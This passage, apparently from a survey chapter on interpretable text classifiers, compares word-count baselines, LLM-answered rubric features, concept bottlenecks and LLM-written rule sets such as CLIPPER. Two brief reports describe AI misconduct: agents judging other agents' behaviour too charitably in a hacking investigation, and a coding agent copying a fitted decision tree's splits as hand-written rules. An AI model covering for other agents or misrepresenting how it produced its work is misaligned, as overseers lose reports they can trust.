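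Naive Bayes, which in effect adds up one weight per word, averaged 0.499. The best language model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.495 with three similar labelled articles in its prompt. SciDeBERTa, a transformer pretrained on scientific text, averaged 0.531, and a tuned random forest on word counts was the most accurate at 0.556. Some gaps were much larger than those between the averages. On opioids, for example, naive Bayes scored 0.095 and SciDeBERTa 0.349. The language models were small or inexpensive, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

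### What happens when the words are shuffled

*Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested how much word order mattered on GLUE, then a standard set of English-language tasks. It took examples that BERT and two related models had classified correctly, shuffled the words of one sentence in each, and ran the models again. The classes were balanced, so guessing would get 50% right. The last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the distance from 100% to 50%.

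| Task | Still correct after shuffling | Share of the way to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 99% |
| Does one text imply the other? | 75.7% | 49% |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 34% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 32% |
| Is a film comment positive? | 84.0% | 32% |
| Does a passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 21% |

Pham and colleagues emphasise that, on every task except grammar, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed correct after shuffling. But half would stay correct by chance, so the last column is a better measure, and it shows that shuffling hurt performance substantially.

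Some of that damage may have come from the strangeness of scrambled text. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), a program received only the bag of words, searched for a plausible order, and passed the result to BERT. This preserved at least 94% of the accuracy on sentiment, 95% on implication and 97% on similarity, so the bag held nearly all the information these tasks required. But a weighted sum may not be able to extract that information, because the program used a language model's knowledge of which orders are plausible.

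*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) limits what one can conclude from such experiments. Models trained on shuffled text still held traces of the original order, partly because earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, which kept each word's pieces in sequence. Many language tasks outside GLUE also do need word order, so the high scores on shuffled text reflect GLUE's examples as much as they reflect language. Deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing needed little word order in GLUE, but in PAWS, where the pairs share nearly all their words, a bag of words did no better than always answering "no".

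### Features that measure style

Some handcrafted features describe the form of a text and ignore its meaning. The Flesch reading-ease formula, from 1948, is a transparent model with two of them:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means an easier text. "The zip broke within a week and the shop refused a refund" has 12 words and 15 syllables, so it scores about 89, which counts as easy. The same words in a random order get the same score, though they would be hard to read. Authorship studies likewise count small words such as "upon" and "while", which writers use out of habit whatever their subject.

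One might expect such features to do well when the label concerns style. Translated text is a good test because translations tend to differ slightly from texts originally written in the language. In *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification*, Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2021) used paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of them translations. They gave a linear support vector machine 108 handcrafted features, including word length, variety of vocabulary, counts of each part of speech, and measures of how predictable the wording was. The table gives three of the six language pairs, including those with the smallest and largest gaps.

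| Text | 108 style features | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, original or from Spanish | 76.2% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| English, original or from German | 67.6% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Spanish, original or from English | 66.7% | 87.0% | 91.4% |

Handcrafted features are generally weak for language, and here the 108 style features trail BERT by 18 to 25 points. But fastText, a small network that averages learned lists of numbers for words and n-grams, comes within 3.5 to 5.6 points of BERT. Most of the information was therefore in words and short phrases, and the style features did not capture it. Part of fastText's advantage may come from subject matter, since politicians from different countries mention different places and parties.

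The most accurate model, BERT, did much worse when the source language changed. After training to recognise English translated from Spanish, it was right 91.9% of the time on that task but only 64.7% on English translated from German, so it had partly learned features specific to Spanish rather than to translation in general. The handcrafted features transferred even worse. After training on three languages together, they scored at or near chance on four of the six individual pairs and no higher than 58.5% on any.

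Detecting machine-written text raises the same problem, because each new language model may write differently from the ones that produced the training examples. High accuracy on text from older models is weak evidence that a detector built on style features will work on text from current ones. The detector needs retesting whenever the models change.

### Whether anyone can read the weights

Like Suvanto's classifier, these word-count models can be understood one prediction at a time but not as a whole. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) rates software vulnerabilities from short descriptions, and its word-count baselines use up to 50,000 features, far too many for a person to take in together. Górski and colleagues used runs of characters, which are even harder to interpret. In English, "fun" occurs in both "funny" and "refund", so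 its weight has no single meaning.

Some weights reflect accidents of the dataset, like the message headers that revealed which newsgroup posts were about atheism. In the raw diplomatic cables, many paragraphs began with a code such as "(S)" for secret, and some sentences stated the classification. Logistic regression had an F1 of 99.0% on the raw text and 86.83% after Zainab and colleagues removed these markers.

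They then read the 15 strongest words for each class and found only general English vocabulary. This was a quick check that the markers were gone, and it would be much harder to do with BERT. But it doesn't explain why a cable is secret, and it can't rule out subtler accidental cues, such as length. The typical sensitive cable has 276 words and the typical unrestricted one 64. A model using length alone did much worse than the others, so length isn't enough by itself, but the word weights could still partly depend on it.

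Gao and colleagues tried to make word features both more accurate and easier to read. Their Tsetlin machine classifies texts with rules such as "basketball and winning and team and olympic". On its own, it was 88.3% accurate on AG News. Accuracy rose to 94.8%, within one percentage point of BERT-large, when BERT grouped similar articles and the team added each group's keywords to its articles. Readers can follow the rules, but they can't trace the full calculation from the original text to the answer because they can't see how BERT chose the group.

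### A test to run first

A word-count baseline takes little work, so it makes sense to fit one before choosing a model. A reasonable start is the recipe in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, which fits logistic regression to TF-IDF values for words and word pairs and drops terms that occur in only one text. It keeps common words, since "not" and "without" can change the meaning. The next step is to fine-tune a transformer on the same examples, or to prompt a language model if there are only a few hundred. The last step is to compare that model with the baseline on three kinds of text.

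1. **Ordinary text**, held back from training. Count the texts on which only one of the models is right. If there are 40 among 400 and the transformer wins 25 of them, its lead is 2.5 points but could easily be chance. With 250 wins out of 400 disagreements among 4,000 texts, the lead is the same size and almost certainly real.
2. **Reworded text.** Ask people to rewrite a few hundred of the held-back texts. Some should keep their meaning in new words, so that "the shop refused a refund" becomes "they wouldn't give me my money back". Others should change their label with as few new words as possible, as in "the shop never refused a refund".
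3. **Outside text**, from another source or a later period. It needs enough examples of every class, including ordinary harmless ones, and both models should keep the cut-offs chosen earlier. On the outside prompts in Polish, a program that flagged everything as crime would have had a micro F1 of about 0.91, well above both real models.

The second comparison is most often missing. Górski and colleagues credit HerBERT with coping better with paraphrase, but their comparison with word counts includes no paraphrased texts. They did test HerBERT on disguised spelling, where repeating letters within words cut its macro F1 on the outside prompts from 0.496 to 0.296. Using a short program to remove the extra letters beforehand raised it back to 0.476. Transformers therefore need this test too, especially if people have a reason to evade them.

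If the gap is small on all three kinds of text, the word-count model is probably good enough. If the gap is large only on reworded text, the training examples happen to express their meaning in stock phrases, and the choice depends on how much future writers will vary their wording. If both models fail on outside text, switching between them won't help much, and the training data or the cut-offs need attention. If word counts score 99% on a task that people find difficult, the first step is to check the largest weights for a marker like "(S)".

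## Features stated in words and judged by a language model

"The shop refused a refund" and "they wouldn't give me my money back" share no words, so word counts don't show that they are related. A language model can recognize that both describe a denied refund, and some recent classifiers use language models to compute their features. A rubric feature is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as "Did the shop refuse to return the customer's money?", that is written in plain words and answered by a language model.

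A language model proposes a short list of such questions and answers them for every text. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each answer. Suppose a model that detects complaints has a constant of −1 and adds 1.5 if the product broke, adds 1.2 if the shop refused a request, and subtracts 2 if the reviewer recommends the product. For the review about the zip, the answers are yes, yes and no, so s = −1 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, which gives an 85% chance of a complaint. The sum is easy to follow. The language model handles negation, irony and pronouns when it answers the questions, so the formula doesn't show how it does this.

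### Detectors, phrase weights and concept bottlenecks

The idea is older than today's chatbots. Lee, An and colleagues (2021), in *Micromodels for Efficient, Explainable, and Reusable Systems*, built 20 small yes-or-no detectors for signs of mental illness in social media posts, such as self-blame and loss of concentration. Eight looked for keywords and one was a support vector machine. The other eleven used BERT to compare each post with a list of example sentences, and returned yes if any similarity was above 0.85. An EBM then predicted a person's condition, mainly from the share of their posts that set off each detector.

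On Twitter users, this system had the highest AUC in the comparison for distinguishing people with post-traumatic stress disorder from a control group (0.936) and from people with depression (0.892). For distinguishing people with depression from the control group, it scored 0.821, while the best competitor scored 0.904. Lee and colleagues found it hard to test the detectors separately, so a reader of the EBM's curves doesn't know how often the "self-blame" detector really finds self-blame.

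Singh and Gao (2022), in *Emb-GAM*, kept words and phrases as the features and used BERT to set their weights:

weight of a phrase = w · φ(phrase)

Here φ(phrase) is the list of numbers that BERT computes for the phrase on its own, and w is a single learned list of the same length. Training therefore fits 768 numbers instead of one weight per phrase, and the formula also gives weights to phrases absent from the training texts. "Not bad" can have a positive weight even though "not" and "bad" both have negative weights.

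In *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023), Singh, Askari and colleagues renamed this model Aug-Linear and added Aug-Tree, a decision tree whose splits test for groups of similar phrases. If the tree-building algorithm picks "dull", a language model adds phrases such as "dreary" and "lackluster".

| Task (two classes each) | TF-IDF | Aug-Linear | Fine-tuned BERT |
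|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 84.9% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 75.9% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| SST2 film reviews | 83.4% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.2% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

Aug-Linear closes roughly half the gap on the first two tasks and hardly any of it on the tweets. It makes predictions from a stored table of phrase weights, without running a language model. But with phrases of up to three words, the table for Rotten Tomatoes has about 258,000 entries, so it is as hard to read in full as Suvanto's list of n-grams.

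A concept bottleneck model is much shorter. It predicts the values of a few named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those values alone. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* by Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to invent the concepts and measure them. Suppose the model so far uses only food quality and atmosphere. It cannot distinguish a three-star review that praises both but complains of a limited menu from a five-star review that praises everything. GPT-4 is given such errors and proposes a new concept, "menu variety". The system keeps the concept if it improves the predictions, and tries 30 in all.

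On three sentiment classification tasks, this model averaged 89.6%, close to a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (90.0%) and far above naive Bayes on word statistics (64.3%). It was expensive because it queried GPT-4 once per concept for every text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) avoids these queries by training a layer of the network to score the concepts.

### A rubric that learns from its errors

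Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, used yes-or-no questions and one query per text. They took 500 examples of each task, with 400 for training and 100 for testing. One language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did both jobs:

1. It reads a description of the task, the possible labels and some labelled examples, and writes a rubric of ten features.
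2. It answers all ten for each training text and returns a row of ten ones and zeros.
3. A logistic regression learns the weights, and five-fold cross-validation measures its accuracy.
4. A program lists the most frequent confusions between classes, how often each feature is "yes" in each class, and how much accuracy changes without each feature.
5. Haiku receives these lists, keeps the most useful features and rewrites the others. The new rubric replaces the old one only if cross-validated accuracy improves.

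Steps 2 to 5 repeat up to 15 times, and most of the improvement comes early. In the emotion task, exclamation marks fitted several emotions, so Haiku replaced that feature with one for concrete threats, which point to anger.

The table gives average test accuracy over three splits of the data, with standard deviations in brackets. In direct classification, Haiku itself predicted the label, without any labelled examples.

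| Task | TF-IDF | First rubric | Final rubric | Direct classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 80.0% (4.1) | 82.7% (0.5) | 81.3% (2.6) | 89.7% (1.2) |
| GoEmotions, 7 emotions | 31.3% (8.2) | 34.7% (6.2) | 41.0% (1.6) | 38.7% (3.7) |
| HELOC, credit risk | 62.3% (6.0) | 65.3% (5.7) | 69.0% (2.2) | 50.7% (1.7) |
| Average | 57.9% | 60.9% | 63.8% | 59.7% |

Each split has about 100 test cases, so an accuracy of 41% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Averaging three splits reduces that to about 6 points at best. The final rubric beats direct classification by two points on GoEmotions and improves on the first rubric by an average of three, so both differences could be due to chance. Direct classification's lead on AG News is probably real, and the 18-point gap on credit risk certainly is. The search may also have used some of the test cases in the three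 splits already, which would favour the final rubric.

When Haiku 4.5 classified credit applicants directly, it called 77% to 85% of them risky, although only half were. The accuracy figure doesn't show this bias. The logistic regression had learned from 400 labelled applicants while Haiku was given none, and a few examples in the prompt might have corrected much of the bias. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model. A stronger one would probably be better at both classifying directly and answering the ten questions, so these gaps are weak evidence of how the two approaches would compare using the best models of late 2026.

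More importantly, Butler and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary scorecard or tree on the same 400 rows. They turned the numerical columns into text before Haiku read them, and compared the rubric only with methods that read this text. A tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy on HELOC, the set of FICO credit records they used, though with many more training rows. Since the final rubric consists of thresholds on the numerical columns, a few lines of code could answer its questions without errors or cost.

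### One credit decision worked through

The first two columns below are a shortened version of the published HELOC rubric. The applicant is invented. A "trade" in a credit report is an account, and "revolving burden" is the share of the credit-card limit in use.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving burden above 40% | 0.652 | 55%: yes | 0.652 |
| Fewer than 15 satisfactory trades | 0.539 | 22: no | 0 |
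| "Illegal trade" within 12 months | 0.505 | 6 months ago: yes | 0.505 |
| "Legal trades" below 90% | 0.399 | 85%: yes | 0.399 |
| First trade under 100 months ago, and 3 or more opened in the last year | 0.374 | 150 months ago: no | 0 |
| 2 or more banks with a high ratio | 0.314 | 1: no | 0 |
| More than 1 trade insolvent for over 60 days | 0.285 | 2: yes | 0.285 |
| 3 or more inquiries in 6 months, and at most 25 trades | 0.131 | 1 inquiry: no | 0 |
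| At most 5 trades, and 2 or more opened in the last year | 0.088 | 26 trades: no | 0 |
| Instalment burden above 85% | 0.050 | 60%: no | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.841. The paper prints the weights without signs and omits the constant. All ten features describe warning signs, so each presumably raises the risk. With an invented constant of −1.3, s = 0.541 and the chance of being a bad risk is 63%. If the applicant paid off enough card debt to bring the burden below 40%, s would fall to −0.111 and the chance to 47%, which would change the decision. That one answer multiplies the odds of being a bad risk by 1.9, whatever the constant is.

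American law requires lenders to give this kind of reason when they refuse credit, though Butler and colleagues caution that legal use would need further checks for fairness and proxy discrimination. Some of the wording would confuse an applicant. For example, "illegal trade" probably means an overdue account, not a crime. The rubric's threshold is more than one insolvent trade, but the paper's example explanation counts one or more, so the two versions would give different answers for an applicant with exactly one.

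### Finding features by comparing texts in pairs

A language model given a whole collection at once may miss some of the differences within it. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) therefore had a model compare two texts at a time, describe how they differed and pick the stronger one on each point. They used another query to group these descriptions into a shared list of features. A statistical model then estimated each text's score on each feature.

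Let Δ be the difference between two texts' scores on one feature, and let σ be the function that logistic regression uses to turn a sum into a probability. The statistical model assumes

chance that the comparison mentions the feature = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

chance that the text shown first wins, if mentioned = σ(Δ + β)

The term 2 cosh Δ, or e^Δ + e^(−Δ), grows with the size of the difference in either direction. The constant γ reflects how readily the language model mentions this feature, and β its bias towards whichever text comes first. With γ = −2 and β = 0.2, the model mentions Python skills in 21% of comparisons between two equal job applications. If the first is 3 points stronger, the model mentions them 73% of the time, and when it does, it favours the first in 96% of cases. A comparison that doesn't mention a feature therefore suggests that the two texts are similar in that respect.

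To test whether this method finds the right features, the team generated 200 cover letters with 16 relevant qualities planted in them, such as years of experience. The pairwise method recovered all 16. GPT-5.4, given all 200 letters at once, recovered 13, and spending more on scoring didn't help it find the other three. The pairwise method cost $3.45, and the single reading cost $0.26. Real texts are harder because their qualities overlap, whereas the team made the planted ones nearly independent.

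The team also used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. The task was to pick the successful reply from each of 800 pairs.

| Features | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted by earlier researchers | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| Found by pairwise comparison | 29 | 62.6% |
| The same, without those with unreliable scores | 16 | 62.1% |
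| Text embedding without named features | 3,072 | 61.6% |
| Suggested by GPT-5.4 without seeing any posts | 16 | 61.3% |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% |
| None: a language model picks the reply | – | 56.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the first five methods are effectively tied. Sixteen readable features do as well as thousands of unreadable ones, which is a good result for transparency. But persuasion is noisy, and choosing the longer reply does nearly as well. Asking a language model for features without showing it any data also did about as well, so the comparisons are more clearly useful for describing the collection than for predicting who wins an argument.

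### Wrong answers

The weights in all these models are readable, but the feature values come from a language model, which is a black box. A single wrong value can change the decision, as it would if Haiku misread the invented applicant's card debt. If each of ten answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right in only about 60% of cases, although many of the errors would be on features with little weight.

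The accuracy of the answers depends heavily on the question. Ludan and colleagues asked GPT-4 and crowd workers the same questions. Averaged over the concepts, GPT-4's answers matched the workers' 82% of the time on restaurant reviews but only 57% of the time on fake news. One of the fake-news concepts was whether facts in the article had been checked, which GPT-4 answered without any outside source.

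GPT-4 is now old, but a 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, reports that even the best language models make errors when applying rubrics, and that their judgments change when a criterion is reworded. Butler and colleagues write that developers should validate the answers separately from the final accuracy, but they don't report doing so. For the credit records, they could have compared every answer with the original column.

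Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a concept layer to a BERT classifier and measured how accurately it detected concepts and classified texts on several tasks. On news topics, it was 90.6% accurate with 12 concepts, but its F1 for detecting the concepts was only 74.5%. Correcting the concept values by hand raised its accuracy on topics to 91.8%. Another language model supplied the reference answers for the concepts, so the true error rate for detecting them may be different.

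### Answers that carry more than the question asks

Bhan and colleagues also tested the model from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* on film genres. It was 91.4% accurate, nearly the same as the original BERT classifier, but its F1 for the concepts was 29.8%. The test may be harsh, because it converted the model's numerical concept scores to yes or no. But if a model often gets the concepts wrong and still usually gets the genre right, its concept scores must contain other information about the genre.

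Researchers call this leakage. It is easiest to see when the answer is a score. Suppose a network answers "Does the review mention a zip?" with 0.93 for an angry review and 0.71 for a happy one. Both scores mean yes, but a logistic regression can use the difference between them to detect anger. A reader would then see a large weight on zips and draw the wrong conclusion. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the label as

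I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Y is the label, C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's value for it, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Most direct tests of leakage use images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained models after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contained no information about the picture or its class. A model that still classifies the images well must be passing information through its concept scores that did not come from the labels. A design with continuous scores leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

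But a low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

Butler's design prevents the most obvious form of leakage, because the answers are only ones and zeros and nobody trains Haiku to make them more useful to the logistic regression. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes the same two precautions with images, using discrete concepts and training the classifier separately from the model that produces them. Leakage could still occur in borderline cases. If a review says that the zip "could be better", yes and no are both defensible answers to whether the review complains about quality, and its overall tone may determine Haiku's answer.

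People show a related tendency that psychologists call the halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion raises their marks on the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay marking as the correlation between marks for separate traits after controlling for the essay's overall quality. On two sets of essays, language models showed the effect, but less than people did: the typical model scored 0.19 and 0.37, while the two human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. The usual precaution, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes, is to ask each question separately, but ten features would then require ten queries per text instead of Butler's one.

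The cover letters allow a direct test on text because Arnaudo and colleagues knew the true value of each planted quality. On average, a quality had only a small correlation with features meant to measure something else, 0.090 compared with a similarly small 0.109 for the features from the single reading.

The question itself can also restate the label. "Is the customer dissatisfied?" is a readable feature of a complaint, but a transparent model that relies on it leaves the whole decision to the language model. Ludan and colleagues judged that 15% of GPT-4's concepts on six tasks had this fault. A person can spot the fault by reading the list of questions, which is much easier than finding leakage in scores.

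### Questions that are too coarse

Even when the language model answers every question correctly, its answers leave out information about the text. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and any two texts with the same combination must get the same prediction. The table shows how this affected five of Ludan's tasks. The black boxes were BERT, a relative of BERT, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

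| Task | Naive Bayes | Concept model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 64.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 36.8% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| News topic | 71.6% | 86.0% | 91.2% |
| Patent category | 28.2% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| Fake news | 41.9% | 75.5% | 95.0% |

Sentiment divides naturally into questions about food, service and price. The concept model is 14 points behind on patents and 19.5 points behind on fake news, which have no such natural division. Wrong answers to the questions explain some of the fake-news gap. The near-tie on implication needs checking, because it is hard to split that task into independent questions without one of them being the task itself.

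On AG News, Haiku was 7 to 8 points more accurate when it chose the topic directly than when it answered ten questions. The same model read the same articles both times, so most of the difference probably comes from what the questions left out. Butler's prompt told Haiku to write features that check for specific words, phrases or names and to avoid any that need subjective judgement. This makes the answers easier to verify, but several of the emotion features are little more than word lists ("nervous, worried, anxious, scared, terrified"), which loses much of the advantage of having a language model read the text.

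A more flexible formula doesn't seem to recover the lost accuracy. When *IDEA* (2026) replaced the logistic regression in a similar system with a small neural network, accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points over three tasks, which was not significant. More or better questions help more. *AnyBottle* (2026) repeatedly adds the concept that best explains the current errors, and stays close to the black box on six image and two text datasets with relatively few concepts. But Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, point out that searching through many concepts takes a lot of computation because a language model has to evaluate each one on the training data.

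### Whether people can check the answers

Supporters of these models reply that people don't need to understand how the language model reached an answer if they can check the answer. A credit officer can look up whether card debt is above 40% of the limit, and an applicant can dispute the finding. Ludan's system also quotes the passage behind each answer, so a reader knows where to look.

Checking the language model's answers is a strong way to deal with wrong ones, provided that somebody does it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the model wrongly answers yes and how often it wrongly answers no to each question, which requires human answers for comparison. Ten questions and 100 texts require 1,000 human answers. Even then, the estimates are rough. If 5 of the model's 100 answers to one question are wrong, the true error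 rate is probably between 2% and 11%.

Checking single answers is less effective at detecting leakage, because each borderline answer may look acceptable even if the answers together are biased towards the label. A better test is to fit the same logistic regression to the human answers. If the language model's answers predict the label better than careful human answers, they probably contain information beyond what the questions ask for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage similarly, by comparing classifiers trained on true and predicted concept values. Neither check helps with coarse questions, which still require comparing the model with a black box that reads the full text.

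Checkable answers are also more useful when people can't check the final label directly. A reader who can verify ten answers about a news article can see its topic just as quickly, so the rubric adds little except a way to study the model. Nobody can look up whether a loan applicant will default next year, but anyone with the credit report can check the ten answers. Vague questions remove this advantage, as Glenn Rodríguez found with the question about "notable disciplinary issues".

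## Rules written by a language model that run without it

Rubric features need a language model to answer questions about every new text. The model can instead write the whole classifier once, as a short program. People can then read the program and run it on an ordinary computer without the language model.

Rules like these can reduce bias as well as cost. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. While investigating a hacking incident involving AI agents, METR's researchers worked with other agents to classify messages using simple regular expressions, which are search patterns for text (for example, one or two digits followed by the name of a month). Having the agents classify the messages directly would have been riskier, because METR found that they tended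 to describe other agents' behaviour too charitably.

### How CLIPPER builds a set of rules

Kumar and colleagues' system, CLIPPER, adapts a rule learner from 1999 called SLIPPER. SLIPPER finds each rule by a greedy search through possible conditions, while CLIPPER asks a language model for the rule. An ordinary program does the rest:

1. It gives every training example a weight.
2. It draws up to 100 examples, favouring those with high weights, and sends them to the language model with their labels.
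3. The model returns one rule, a Python function that matches an example only if all of its conditions hold.
4. The program tests the rule on the whole training set and calculates a weight for it.
5. It lowers the weights of the examples that the rule got right, raises the weights of those it got wrong, and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the task is to find spam. Let p be the total weight of the spam messages that a rule matches, q the total weight of the ordinary messages it matches, and n the number of training examples. The rule's weight is

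α = ½ × log((p + ε) / (q + ε)), with ε = 1/(2n)

The small constant ε keeps α finite when a rule matches no ordinary messages. The program then multiplies the weight of each matched spam message by e^(−α) and that of each matched ordinary message by e^α, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. If √p − √q is too small, it rejects the rule and adjusts the starting score b instead. The finished classifier computes

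F(x) = b + the sum of α over the rules that match x

and calls the message spam if F(x) is above zero.

Suppose four of ten messages are spam and every message starts with a weight of 0.1. The same formula, applied to all ten messages at once, gives a starting score of b = ½ × log(0.45/0.65) = −0.184. Reweighting by this score raises the weight of each spam message to 0.123 and lowers the weight of each ordinary one to 0.085.

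In round 1, the model proposes the rule "contains the word 'free'". It matches three spam messages and one ordinary message, "Are you free tonight?", so p = 0.368, q = 0.085 and α = 0.565. The spam message that the rule missed now has a weight of 0.135, and the other three have 0.077 each. In a larger training set, the next sample would therefore be more likely to include the missed message.

In round 2, the model proposes "contains a web link", which matches only the missed message and one of the other three. So p = 0.212, q = 0 and α = 0.829.

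| Messages | Weight before round 1 | Weight before round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 spam, "free" but no link | 0.123 each | 0.077 each | 0.381 |
| 1 spam, "free" and a link | 0.123 | 0.077 | 1.210 |
| 1 spam, a link only | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.645 |
| "Are you free tonight?" | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.381 |
| 5 other ordinary messages | 0.085 each | 0.094 each | −0.184 |

The classifier gets nine messages right but labels "Are you free tonight?" as spam. Every rule the program keeps raises the score, so only lowering b can correct this mistake. Catching the two spam messages with the same score would then require a more specific rule, such as "free" followed by "entry" or "prize".

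### Results on tables

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight yes-or-no tasks, including COMPAS and the FICO credit records, mostly with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. With 1,200 training rows, CLIPPER's average error on the seven larger datasets was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for SLIPPER when it also had to build each rule from a sample of 100 rows. CLIPPER had the lower error at all nine training sizes, so the language model writes better rules from the same examples.

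SLIPPER doesn't have to work from samples, however, and its error fell to 22.0% with all 1,200 rows. CLIPPER's error was 21.7% when its prompt also listed the best single condition that SLIPPER's search found for each column. But 15 one-split trees fitted by ordinary boosting also had an error of 21.7%, and they are about as easy to read. The language model therefore adds little on tables with this many rows. The comparison doesn't include a strong black box, so it can't show how far these methods are from the best possible accuracy.

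The rule sets are short, with a median size between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version of CLIPPER and the number of training rows. However, one version produced sets of 1 to 74 rules. One rule for predicting an income above $50,000 applies to people who are married, are at least 30, have at least a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. Only the rules that match a person affect the prediction, so an explanation of one decision is usually shorter than the full set.

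With 400 of the credit records, CLIPPER was 69.1% accurate. Butler and colleagues' final rubric, trained on 400 records of the same kind, was 69.0% accurate, though on different test rows. The rubric needs a language model for every applicant.

Asking the model for rules one at a time, over repeated rounds, gave an error of 22.4% with 1,200 rows, compared with 24.8% when the same setup had the model write the complete classifier in one attempt. The choice of model mattered less, since six models came within 1.5 points of each other on 250 rows.

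Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to several coding agents and asked for readable rules. OpenAI's Sol had the lowest error in the study's tests on 250 rows, averaging 20.7% over all its runs on the seven datasets, but in 10 of 24 runs it installed standard machine-learning software. In one of those runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits into its answer as if-then rules. Its average error rose to 22.9% after the team explicitly banned this. Much of the difference came from one dataset, but the result suggests that a language model does best on tables when it can use an ordinary learning algorithm. The rules are equally readable either way, and a reader can't tell from them how the agent found them.

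### Trees from a handful of examples

A language model's knowledge is most useful when there are very few labelled rows. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) prompted a model for a complete decision tree from only the column names. In *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025) followed the steps of the CART algorithm, but had the model estimate the probabilities that CART normally calculates from data.

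*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) added a few labelled rows. The model first uses the column names to write single conditions such as "age is at least 20", and a program then uses the labelled rows to arrange them into a tree. Finally, the model reviews each leaf and changes any label it is confident is wrong. With two labelled rows per class, these trees averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight datasets, compared with 63.7% for CART and 62.6% and 56.4% for the two earlier methods.

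The tree's advantage over logistic regression can disappear with a few dozen more labelled rows. On one dataset, the tree scored 76.2% and logistic regression 55.8% with six labelled rows, but with 48 the tree scored 84.0% and logistic regression 85.5%.

### What happens when the names are removed

To test whether CLIPPER relies on background knowledge, Kumar and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in the tables with an arbitrary identifier, such as "a01" for a column or "v1" for a category. The numbers stayed the same, so an ordinary learning algorithm would have lost no information it could use.

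With 250 training rows, CLIPPER's average error on the eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER's error on the same rows was 23.1%, so CLIPPER's small lead depended entirely on the names. Across the datasets, the change in error ranged from a rise of 2.7 points on predicting which customers leave a phone company to a fall of 2.2 points on predicting who goes to college. Error rose by 2.5 points on COMPAS and hardly changed on the credit records.

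The names could help a model apply general knowledge, such as that customers with monthly contracts leave more often, or remember the dataset itself. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, cites evidence that language models can reproduce rows of classic datasets word for word and predict better on datasets they saw in training. Removing the names makes both kinds of knowledge harder to use, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

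Memorised labels can't explain the whole advantage on text, because CLIPPER also made fewer errors than SLIPPER on a collection whose labels appeared after Gemini's training ended. The collection contains abstracts of economics papers on inflation, labelled by whether each paper uses machine learning. With 750 labelled abstracts, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% and SLIPPER's was 8.4%. With 50, the errors were 13.2% and 17.7%.

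### Spam, sentiment and bank queries

CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER is much larger on text. The table gives the error after training on 750 texts. SLIPPER received only the set of words in each text, and the decision tree used TF-IDF values.

| Task | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
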